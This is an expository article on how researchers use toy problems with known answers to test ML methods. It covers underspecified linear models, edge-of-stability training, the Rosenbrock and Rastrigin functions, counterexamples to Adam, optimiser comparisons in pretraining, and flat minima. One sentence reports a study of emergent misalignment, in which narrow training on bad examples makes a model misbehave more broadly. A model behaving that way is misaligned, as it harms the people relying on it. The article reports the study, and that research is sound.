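# Analytic toy landscapes as tests of machine-learning methods, and what they show about learned generalisation

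## What a toy landscape is and what a known answer allows

Machine-learning researchers often try a method first on a problem whose right answer they already know. The method may be an optimiser (a procedure that searches for the lowest value of a function), a score for a model's complexity, a tool for working out what happens inside a neural network, or a theory of how learning proceeds. A toy landscape is a simple problem of this kind, defined by an explicit function or a rule for generating data, so that researchers can derive its solutions and failure modes or build them in. The known answer, called the ground truth, can be the lowest point of a function, the rule behind a dataset, a set of features that the researcher planted, or the best possible predictor. Often it has a closed form, an explicit formula that can be evaluated without training or search.

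Other sciences have long worked this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes two kinds of model they use, and a toy landscape can serve as either. It describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted renderings of their targets. These models usually predict poorly and seem to serve other purposes. It describes probing models as ones that nobody expects to teach them anything beyond the model itself. Physicists studied one of these, the φ⁴ model of quantum field theory, to practise hard techniques before applying them to theories of real particles.

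Toy landscapes appeal to machine-learning researchers because they offer control. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) points out that with natural text, a researcher can measure when a model learns each word fragment, but cannot easily change the process that generates the text while holding the rest of training fixed. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the task, its difficulty and the sampling in advance, and can trace a change in the results to its cause.

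### Two surfaces with one name

The word "landscape" covers two different surfaces. An objective surface is the graph of a function over its inputs. Himmelblau's function, a standard test for optimisers, is

f(x, y) = (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)².

Himmelblau's function of x and y is never negative and equals zero at four points, one of which is (3, 2). Anyone can therefore check whether an optimiser has stopped at one of these minima.

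A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a network in training as the architecture, the data, an objective that scores the network on the data, and a learning rule with its starting weights. The objective, or loss, has one value for each setting of the weights, and the graph of these values is the loss landscape. It has as many horizontal directions as the network has weights, and its shape depends on both the data and the architecture.

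One experiment can involve both the surface of a test function and the loss surface of a network trained to approximate it. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tabulated the curvature of several test functions at their minima, then trained small networks to approximate such functions. Training a network to reproduce Himmelblau's function moves its weights towards values at which its outputs match the function at the sampled points, not towards a minimum of the function such as (3, 2).

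The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of either surface. For Himmelblau's function at (3, 2), its diagonal entries are 74 and 34 and its off-diagonal entry is 20. Its eigenvalues, about 82.3 and 25.7, give the curvature in the steepest and shallowest directions. On a loss landscape, researchers commonly use the largest eigenvalue, or the sum of all of them, to measure sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. A flat minimum has low sharpness. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction with no curvature.

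A low point on a loss landscape means a good fit to the training data, but people usually want generalisation, which is good performance on data outside the training set. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% in training but scored 9.78% on the test, which is chance level. The gap grew from about 14 points to about 90 with no change in the network or the optimiser.

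When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, inductive bias is whatever selects among them. It can come from the architecture, the learning rule or the starting weights, and a model with only two weights is enough to show it.

### A rule that the data leave open

Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁, and that a second input x₂ has no influence on y. In the training data, however, x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every example. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For an input (t, t) this prediction is (w₁ + w₂)t, and the correct output is t. Half the mean squared error is then

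L = (s/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

where s is the average of t² over the data. The loss is zero exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1. Its landscape is a valley with a level floor, and the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1000, −999) all lie on that floor. Only (1, 0) is the true rule. Sharpness is no help in picking it out, because the Hessian has the eigenvalues 2s and 0 everywhere.

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, repeatedly subtracts from each weight a small multiple η of the loss's derivative with respect to that weight. Here both derivatives equal s(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Each step multiplies the sum's remaining error, w₁ + w₂ − 1, by 1 − 2ηs, so the sum converges to 1 for any η between 0 and 1/s. Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore converge to (0.5, 0.5). The trained model predicts 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for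 the input (1, −1), but the correct output is 1.

For that input, the prediction is always w₁ − w₂, and training does not change this difference from its initial value. For example, if the weights start at (0.3, −0.2), the prediction is 0.5 both before and after training.

The same thing happens in linear regression with any number of weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) describes the perfect fits that exist when the weights outnumber the independent examples. Each can be reached from any other by adding a vector that doesn't change the predictions on the training data. In the example, these vectors are the multiples of (1, −1). *Direction Matters* (2020) explains which perfect fit gradient descent finds. Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent cannot move at right angles to those inputs, and it ends at the perfect fit closest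 to its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). The norm of (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 and that of the true rule is 1, so in this case gradient descent from zero arrives at the wrong answer because it finds the fit with the smallest norm.

More data from the same source would not expose the error, and neither would a held-out test set in which x₁ = x₂ too. Training and test error would both be zero, and so would the generalisation gap. The error appears only under distribution shift, when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, or when someone compares the weights with the rule. That comparison is possible here because the person who made up the problem knows the rule, which someone with natural data does not.

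D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and give examples with higher stakes. In one, they simulated an epidemic using a textbook model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period D. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, so many pairs of values fit the counts equally well, but the resulting forecasts can differ by orders of magnitude at the epidemic's peak. Another example uses real genetic data, in which many variants are almost perfectly correlated, much as x₁ and x₂ are. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each correlated group. All did about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and the British score barely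 predicted it (a rank correlation of 0.135).

### Five conclusions and what each one needs

A toy problem can support several sorts of conclusion, and they differ in the evidence they call for.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all cases if the claim is exact enough to cover the toy problem. One such claim is that a linear model predicts well on test data only if its weights are small. The weights (1000, −999) have a norm above 1,400, yet they make no error in training or testing if every example has x₁ = x₂ and the target is that shared value. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves the general result: linear models with enough weights can bring training and test error arbitrarily close to zero while the norm grows without limit and the weights lie arbitrarily far from the true ones. Small weights are therefore not necessary for good generalisation, though they may still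 usually go with it, since a counterexample doesn't show how often a pattern holds.

One example, built or found, is enough to show that something is possible. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can produce any labels for n data points in d dimensions; for 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, that is 2,020 weights. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent will find them, so the training runs on random labels were separate evidence. The philosophers of science Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) make a similar distinction in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. They argue that toy models that stand on their own sometimes yield only "how-possibly" understanding, whereas those embedded in a theory can yield "how-actually" understanding if certain conditions hold.

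Checking a measuring method requires a quantity whose value is known, preferably over a range that includes zero. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) runs such a check on a score for how far two separately trained models agree. The researchers planted a signal at doses from 0 to 1. At doses of 0.6 and above, trained models agreed at 0.455 to 0.691, far above untrained ones. At doses up to 0.4, they agreed at 0.035 or less, no higher than untrained models. The score therefore responds to a strong signal, and the researchers interpreted low agreement elsewhere only after it had passed this check. But a low score could also mean that a weak signal was present and either the models failed to learn it or the score missed it. None of the paper's claims about medical models depend on its synthetic model.

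Supporting a claim about mechanism, the internal process that produces a behaviour, requires interventions and a way to exclude rival mechanisms. In the two-weight model the intervention is easy. Raising x₂ alone by 1 raises the trained model's output by 0.5, whereas the true rule would leave it unchanged. In a network, one needs access to the internal units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small systems whose outputs follow identical laws, although the input travels through a loop of units in one and along a single path in the other. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output can distinguish them. If one interior unit is also recorded, about 17 trials distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1.

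He and colleagues also derived a general lower bound on the number of trials needed to gain such knowledge. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, under the best experimental design available. If D* is zero, no experiment of that design can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts an error probability α needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With a 5% error rate and a D* of 0.1, the minimum is about 30 trials.

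One successful intervention does not meet this standard if several mechanisms would pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) could replicate one network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal states causally. It is therefore easier to establish that a set of units suffices than that it is *the* mechanism.

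Of the five uses, only predicting how a larger system will behave needs outside evidence by definition, because the prediction concerns something outside the toy problem. *From Simulation to Experiment* (2025) compared models that identify the state of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons. The models' ranking held on simulated devices that were not in their training data, but changed substantially on laboratory measurements. A prediction can also fail when the mathematics behind it is correct. Earlier work had proved that, for linear regression, plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, finds the smallest-norm fit, while adaptive methods, which adjust the step for each weight, need not. It had linked this difference to worse generalisation by adaptive methods. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*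 (Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi, 2018) found that in practical deep networks adaptive methods could do better than the plain method, even though they produced larger weights.

Some studies include their own test outside the toy setting. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether designs from a small synthetic testing ground hold up in much larger training on real text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Its synthetic dataset let the researchers vary task similarity and difficulty independently, and they found the same qualitative patterns in natural language.

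The other four uses also need outside evidence once someone applies their conclusions to a larger system. Refutation applies most widely, because a claim about all models includes the toy one, but if its defenders restrict the claim to large networks trained on natural data, it no longer covers the toy case. A possibility shown in two dimensions may not arise in practice, and a method that recovers a planted signal may miss a natural one. Mechanisms may not carry over even between near-identical systems. He and colleagues examined five language models that had the same architecture and training recipe and differed only in their random seed. At a strict threshold, some needed two components to carry the answer to a grammatical task and others needed three. They therefore ran new interventions on seven larger models, after registering predictions of how much effort each claim should take to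 establish. They certified 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range of effort.

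## Optimisers tested on quadratics and standard test functions

The simplest landscape for testing an optimiser is a parabola, f(w) = hw²/2, which has one weight, a constant curvature h and a minimum at w = 0. Its derivative is hw, so a gradient descent step with step size η takes w to w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w. Every step multiplies w by the same factor, 1 − ηh, so the distance from the minimum shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < η < 2/h.

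With h = 4 the limit is 0.5. At η = 0.4 the factor is −0.6, so w crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and ten steps reduce its distance from the minimum from 1 to about 0.006. At η = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and ten steps increase the distance from 1 to about 29.

With more than one weight, gradient descent on a quadratic splits into independent one-weight problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. Near the minimum of Himmelblau's function at (3, 2), where the largest eigenvalue is about 82.3, the step size has to stay below about 0.024. Equivalently, for a given step size η, descent is stable only where the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) is below 2/η.

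### The edge of stability

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but a quadratic approximates it close to any point. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness does not always stay below 2/η during training, so the stability condition for a quadratic cannot fully explain why training works. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set, on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness climbed through almost all of training without reaching 2/η, which is 600. At a step size of 0.01, it climbed to 2/η, now 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction by growing amounts, as they would on a parabola. The loss spiked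 about 215 steps later.

Gradient descent would have diverged on a quadratic, but in the network the loss began to fall again, with many short rises, and the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped at the new limit, so the larger step size had been holding it down. They also derived from the quadratic that standard momentum β, which carries over part of the previous step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. The sharpness in their networks levelled off at that value too.

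Small enough steps avoid the edge of stability, but they may have to be very small. In a larger VGG image classifier trained with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. By the quadratic rule, the largest stable step size would be about 0.3 at the start of that run and less than 0.0009 at the peak. Sharpness rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. Under stochastic gradient descent it does not settle at a particular value, although step size and batch size still influence it. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is linked to generalisation. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability as one of the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

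The parabola thus gives the right threshold but the wrong outcome, because it omits the change in curvature along the path. The effect appears if descent also updates h in hw²/2. The derivative with respect to h is w²/2, so each step lowers h by ηw²/2. With η = 0.5, the limit on h is 4. If descent starts at w = 0.1 and h = 4.4, the swings in w first grow by about 20% a step. As they grow, they push h down faster. After 13 steps w is −0.64 and h has fallen to 3.97, which is below the limit, so the swings then shrink.

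This two-variable function lacks whatever makes a network's sharpness rise, so h never climbs back to the limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that reproduces the regime, analyses its training rigorously over a large region, and explains why descent ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, treat networks in general. Suppose that the weights sit at a distance x from a smoothed path, along the steepest direction. Expanding the gradient there gives the gradient on the path, a term proportional to x that produces the swings, and a further term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. A quadratic has no such third term. Because of it, every step also descends on the sharpness, more strongly the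 wider the swing. Over many steps the term in x averages to zero, since x changes sign, but the term in x² does not. The smoothed path therefore follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, namely 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖², where the brackets denote the inner product. With that value, the flow amounts to removing from the loss gradient the component that would change the sharpness.

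The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. On a small-scale image task with a vision transformer, the predicted path stayed close to the actual one, and the formula for σ² matched the measured size of the swings. Gradient flow, the usual continuous approximation to gradient descent, drifted away from the actual path once training reached the edge of stability. The theory covers only full-batch training and does not explain why sharpness rises.

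### Two standard test functions

Optimisation researchers also use functions that are hard in a chosen way. The Rosenbrock function,

f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)²,

has a narrow valley along the curve y = x² and a minimum of zero at (1, 1). The Hessian there has eigenvalues of about 1,002 and 0.4. The larger one limits the step size to about 0.002, and at that step size the error along the valley floor shrinks by only 0.08% a step. Gradient descent needs about 2,900 steps to remove nine tenths of it. The valley also bends, so a method has to change x and y together. Rosenbrock's function tests whether an optimiser can make progress along a curved valley that is steep across and almost level along its length.

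The Rastrigin function tests whether an optimiser can escape from local minima, points lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. For n variables it is

f(x) = 10n + Σ[xᵢ² − 10 cos(2πxᵢ)],

with its lowest value, zero, where every variable is zero. On the usual range from −5.12 to 5.12 each variable has 11 dips, close to the whole numbers from −5 to 5. With 30 variables there are 11³⁰ local minima, or about 10³¹.

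The Rastrigin function is easier to optimise than its number of local minima suggests, because it is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. An optimiser that changes one variable at a time can treat the 30-dimensional version as 30 separate problems with 11 local minima each, or 330 in all. A method may therefore do well on Rastrigin only because it moves along the coordinate axes.

The position of the minimum can also make a method look better than it is. Many standard functions, including Rastrigin's, have their minimum at zero, in the middle of the search range. *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods* (Kůdela, 2022) drew attention to published algorithms that exploit this. Evolutionary algorithms search with a population of candidate solutions, and some drift towards zero wherever the minimum lies. In an article from his employer,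 Brno University of Technology, Kůdela said he had described seven faulty methods.

In a later, larger survey, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) ran 90 algorithms on 13 functions of 30 variables, then shifted each function by a tenth of its search range and ran them again. An algorithm with no bias toward the centre of the search range should do about equally well both times. Kůdela divided the shifted error by the unshifted one, took the geometric mean of the ratios over the 13 functions, and counted a mean above 10 as a centre bias. The mean was 0.97 for Differential Evolution (1997) and about 74,000 for the Runge Kutta Optimizer (2021). By this measure, 47 of the 90 algorithms had a centre bias, the earliest of them from 2012.

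The ratios exaggerate how much worse some results became. Kůdela treats any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, so the Runge Kutta Optimizer's rise to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the simplest function counts as 130 times worse, although the method practically solved the problem both times. It did fail on Rastrigin, where its error rose from 10⁻⁸ to 29.9, roughly the function's value when each of the 30 variables is one local minimum away from its optimal value. One function in the set already had its minimum far from the centre, and none of the five algorithms that Kůdela reports in detail did much worse on it after the shift.

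A test function can be shifted or rotated, and its minimum will still be known. Shifting replaces f(x) by f(x − s), which moves the minimum by a chosen vector s. Rotation mixes the variables, for example by evaluating the two-dimensional Rastrigin function at (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 in place of x and y. A change in x alone then alters both terms, so the function no longer separates into one part for x and one for y. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) describes shifting as a guard against centre bias and rotation as a check for dependence on the coordinate system.

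*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) compares algorithms for building design. Harris Hawks Optimization, one of the 47 algorithms that failed Kůdela's test, came first on centred functions of 30 variables but last when the same functions were shifted and rotated. A designer who relied on the centred functions would have chosen it, although it finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

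### A counterexample to Adam

Adam, the default optimiser for neural networks, adapts the step for each weight to the size of that weight's recent gradients. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradients g and another, v, of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then changes the weight by −αm/√v, where α is the step size. The closer β₁ and β₂ are to 1, the more the averages depend on older gradients. The paper that introduced Adam included a proof of convergence for convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the lowest point. According to the proof, Adam's average regret tends to zero. Regret is the total loss along the way minus the total loss of the best single point chosen in hindsight.

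*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first appeared 2018) refuted this with a one-variable example. The variable x ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss at each step is a straight line whose slope repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, with C above 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is x = −1. The example uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²).

For C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and v settles into a cycle of about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. v is largest at the step with slope 3, so that step moves x left by only 3α/√8.21, or about 1.05α. The two steps with slope −1 move x right by 0.76α and 0.97α. Each cycle therefore moves x about 0.68α right, until x reaches 1, the worst point in the range. Plain gradient descent would move x left by α per cycle.

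Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂ there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. The original proof of Adam's convergence had wrongly assumed that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows. Their variant, AMSGrad, prevents it from growing by using the largest v so far. In the example, AMSGrad divides all three slopes by √8.21, and x moves left, the correct direction, by 0.35α per cycle.

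The example refuted a theorem about all convex problems, but most users kept Adam. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) reports that AMSGrad performed about as well as Adam in practice or slightly worse. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam with these settings fails to converge to the optimum on some convex problem.

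Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain this by the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. In the counterexample, β₁ and β₂ are fixed first and the problem is then chosen to make Adam fail, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune the settings to it. For a fixed class of smooth problems, they prove that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. When the gradient noise does not vanish at the solution, they prove only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of points where the gradient is zero. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge. They also tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image datasets. The error was small for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times larger in a region where both were small. They advise raising β₂ when batches are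 small.

Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the counterexample to every β₁ and β₂ below 1, using slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1. The result also covers AdamW and Muon, which are now common in language-model training. Heilman and Mohanty too choose δ after the optimiser's settings, and the average regret tends to 2δ/3, which is small when δ must be small. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee for these methods but does not conflict with tuning them to a given problem.

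### Simple problems that defeat gradients

Rastrigin's function is hard to optimise because of its local minima. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) describe four families of simple problems on which gradient methods fail or have difficulty for other reasons.

The clearest example is parity. Each input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a secret, randomly chosen subset of the positions is odd or even. The same subset is used for every input. A network with one hidden layer of 10d units can represent any such rule, but training reached lower accuracy as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

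Gradient descent struggles here because the gradient hardly depends on the secret subset. The 2^d possible subsets define rules that are uncorrelated with one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across these rules is at most G²/2^d, where G bounds how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. For d = 30 the divisor is about a billion. The gradient therefore points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, and following it reveals almost nothing about the subset. The bound applies to any architecture, however deep or wide. Elimination can still recover the subset from little more than d noise-free examples, because each one is a linear equation modulo 2.

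In the second family, the task is to compute the parity of k labels, each of which depends on whether a line in a small image slopes up or down. The researchers trained one system on the final answer alone and another on the k separate labels as well. The first system fell further behind as k grew and eventually made no progress, even though it had 20,000 training steps and the second had 2,500.

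Changing the formulation or the update rule fixed the remaining two cases. In the first, two networks that could represent the same piecewise-linear curves differed enormously in training time, because one made the problem far steeper in some directions than in others, as in Rosenbrock's valley. Rescaling the problem sped up training by further orders of magnitude. In the second, the network uses units whose output is constant over wide ranges, so the gradient there is zero. A different update rule, still based on local information, solved this problem.

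### Comparisons in language-model pretraining

Ranking optimisers for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), requires direct comparisons on that task, which none of these problems can replace. Developers of new optimisers had claimed that their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the other optimiser, divided by the number the other optimiser used.

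For models up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimiser by varying one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly lowered the loss and repeating until no change helped. Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW then disappeared. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe, and tuning the learning rate (the step size) alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair, because AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, which uses less memory, needed about 0.6. Comparisons partway through a run were also misleading, because the loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell towards the end.

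The fastest methods were matrix-based. A matrix-based method such as Muon transforms the update for a whole weight matrix at once, whereas Adam rescales each weight's update separately. The speed advantage of matrix-based methods shrank from a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with eight times the standard amount of data, Muon averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is about six times the size of the largest model Wen and colleagues trained.

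In a 2026 sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues link the shrinking advantage to constant weight decay. In many layers, the direction of the weight matrix affects the output but its size does not. Weight decay sets the size at which the matrix settles in these layers, and so how far each update turns it. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of both the matrix and the update. With it, Muon's speed-up over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters was 20–30%, compared with about 10% under ordinary weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, which falls short of the tuning standard in the first paper. The result also does not show whether the earlier prediction for ordinary Muon at 7 billion parameters was right.

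Other comparisons find no decline with model size. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's computation to reach a given loss, with a slight improvement at larger sizes. The experiments scaled Muon's updates to match the size of AdamW's so that both could use the same settings. *ARO* (2026) introduces another matrix-based method and reports gains over Adam that did not diminish in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also warns that storing the weights in 16-bit precision had produced unrealistically large speed-ups over AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites evidence that an optimiser's gains can vanish when researchers adjust its settings wrongly for a larger model, so a decline with size may partly reflect poor tuning.

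Batch size, the amount of data used for each step, matters too. At about the same time as the first *Fantastic* paper, Semenov and colleagues published a comparison that ranked two variants of Adam, Mars and AdEMAMix, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both variants work by averaging out noise. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes matrix-based methods as the winners at large batch sizes in one study, but AdEMAMix and Mars as scaling well to large batches in the other, so batch size may not explain the whole disagreement.

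Which optimiser performs better also depends on whether the comparison fixes the amount of data or the training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two image classifiers with AdamW and Muon from identical starting weights. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. When training time was equal instead, Muon led on images and AdamW on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. That share is for a reference implementation, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the overhead of matrix-based methods to below 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. With a single setting drawn at random from a prepared pool, the expected shortfall on a measure of loss over the whole run was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW.

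## Flat minima, from Himmelblau's function to image classifiers

Two optimisers that reach the same training loss can stop at different minima, and the two models may perform differently on new data. The flat-minima hypothesis is that the model at the flatter minimum will generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. One argument for it is that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss at a flat minimum, so a few digits per weight are enough to record the model, and a model with a short description is less likely to have memorised its data. Another is that the test loss has much the same shape as the training loss but reaches its minimum at slightly different weights, and this shift raises the test loss less when the minimum is flat. On the parabola hw²/2, a shift of 0.1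 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature h is 1, and by 0.5 if h is 100.

The hypothesis inspired a popular training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021. SAM is designed to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. At each step it moves the weights uphill by ρ, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. At the bottom of the parabola, the highest loss within ρ is hρ²/2, so among minima of equal depth SAM's objective is lowest at the one with the lowest curvature. Large step sizes also limit sharpness, holding it near 2/η at the edge of stability.

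### Changing sharpness without changing the function

Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Consider one such unit with a weight on either side of it, so that the network predicts w₂·max(0, w₁x). Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes no prediction. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, half the squared error for positive weights is

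L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights in this way can push the sharpness of any minimum with a nonzero Hessian above any chosen number.

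Measuring flatness by volume, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did, does not help. The measure is the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a tolerance. In the example this region is a band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which gets thinner but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite at every minimum of such networks except those where a whole layer is zero, so it cannot rank them. (The learning coefficient, which the next section covers, depends on how fast such a volume shrinks with the tolerance.)

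This argument shows that sharp minima can generalise, but not that flat ones can generalise badly, because no rescaling in the example brings the sharpness below 2. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, also doubts that the argument matters in practice. Rescaling distorts the gradient as well as the Hessian, yet gradient descent works, and nobody rescales a network in the middle of training. Sharpness might still predict generalisation among the networks that people train.

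Other researchers responded with measures that this rescaling does not affect. The Fisher–Rao norm is calculated from the product of each weight and the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Rescaling multiplies one factor and divides the other, so the product stays the same. Relative Flatness combines the curvature of the loss in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights, and despite its name, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

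These measures can still be unreliable in practice. A classifier usually ends with softmax, a function that turns one score per class into probabilities. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class changes neither the probabilities nor Relative Flatness. But Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this change can make an upper bound on Relative Flatness grow without limit. Other researchers have used this bound, which takes less computation, in place of Relative Flatness.

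### Curvature over inputs and curvature over weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues used both measures to argue that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned, and need not mean poor generalisation. They began with test functions, where no network is involved. The second derivatives of Himmelblau's function are

∂²f/∂x² = 12x² + 4y − 42,  ∂²f/∂y² = 12y² + 4x − 26,  ∂²f/∂x∂y = 4(x + y).

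At (3, 2) these are the 74, 34 and 20 given earlier. The trace, which is the sum of the two diagonal entries and also of the eigenvalues, is 108. All four minima are equally low, but their curvature differs:

| Minimum | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 108.0 | 82.3 |
| (−2.81, 3.13) | 145.4 | 80.6 |
| (3.58, −1.85) | 134.1 | 105.4 |
| (−3.78, −3.28) | 204.5 | 133.8 |

The minimum at (3, 2) is the flattest by trace, but the one at (−2.81, 3.13) is the flattest by largest eigenvalue, so even in two dimensions "flattest" depends on the measure. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that flatness is not necessary for an optimal solution. That is correct for Himmelblau's function as an objective over x and y, but the result does not test the flat-minima hypothesis, because minimising the function involves no training or test data.

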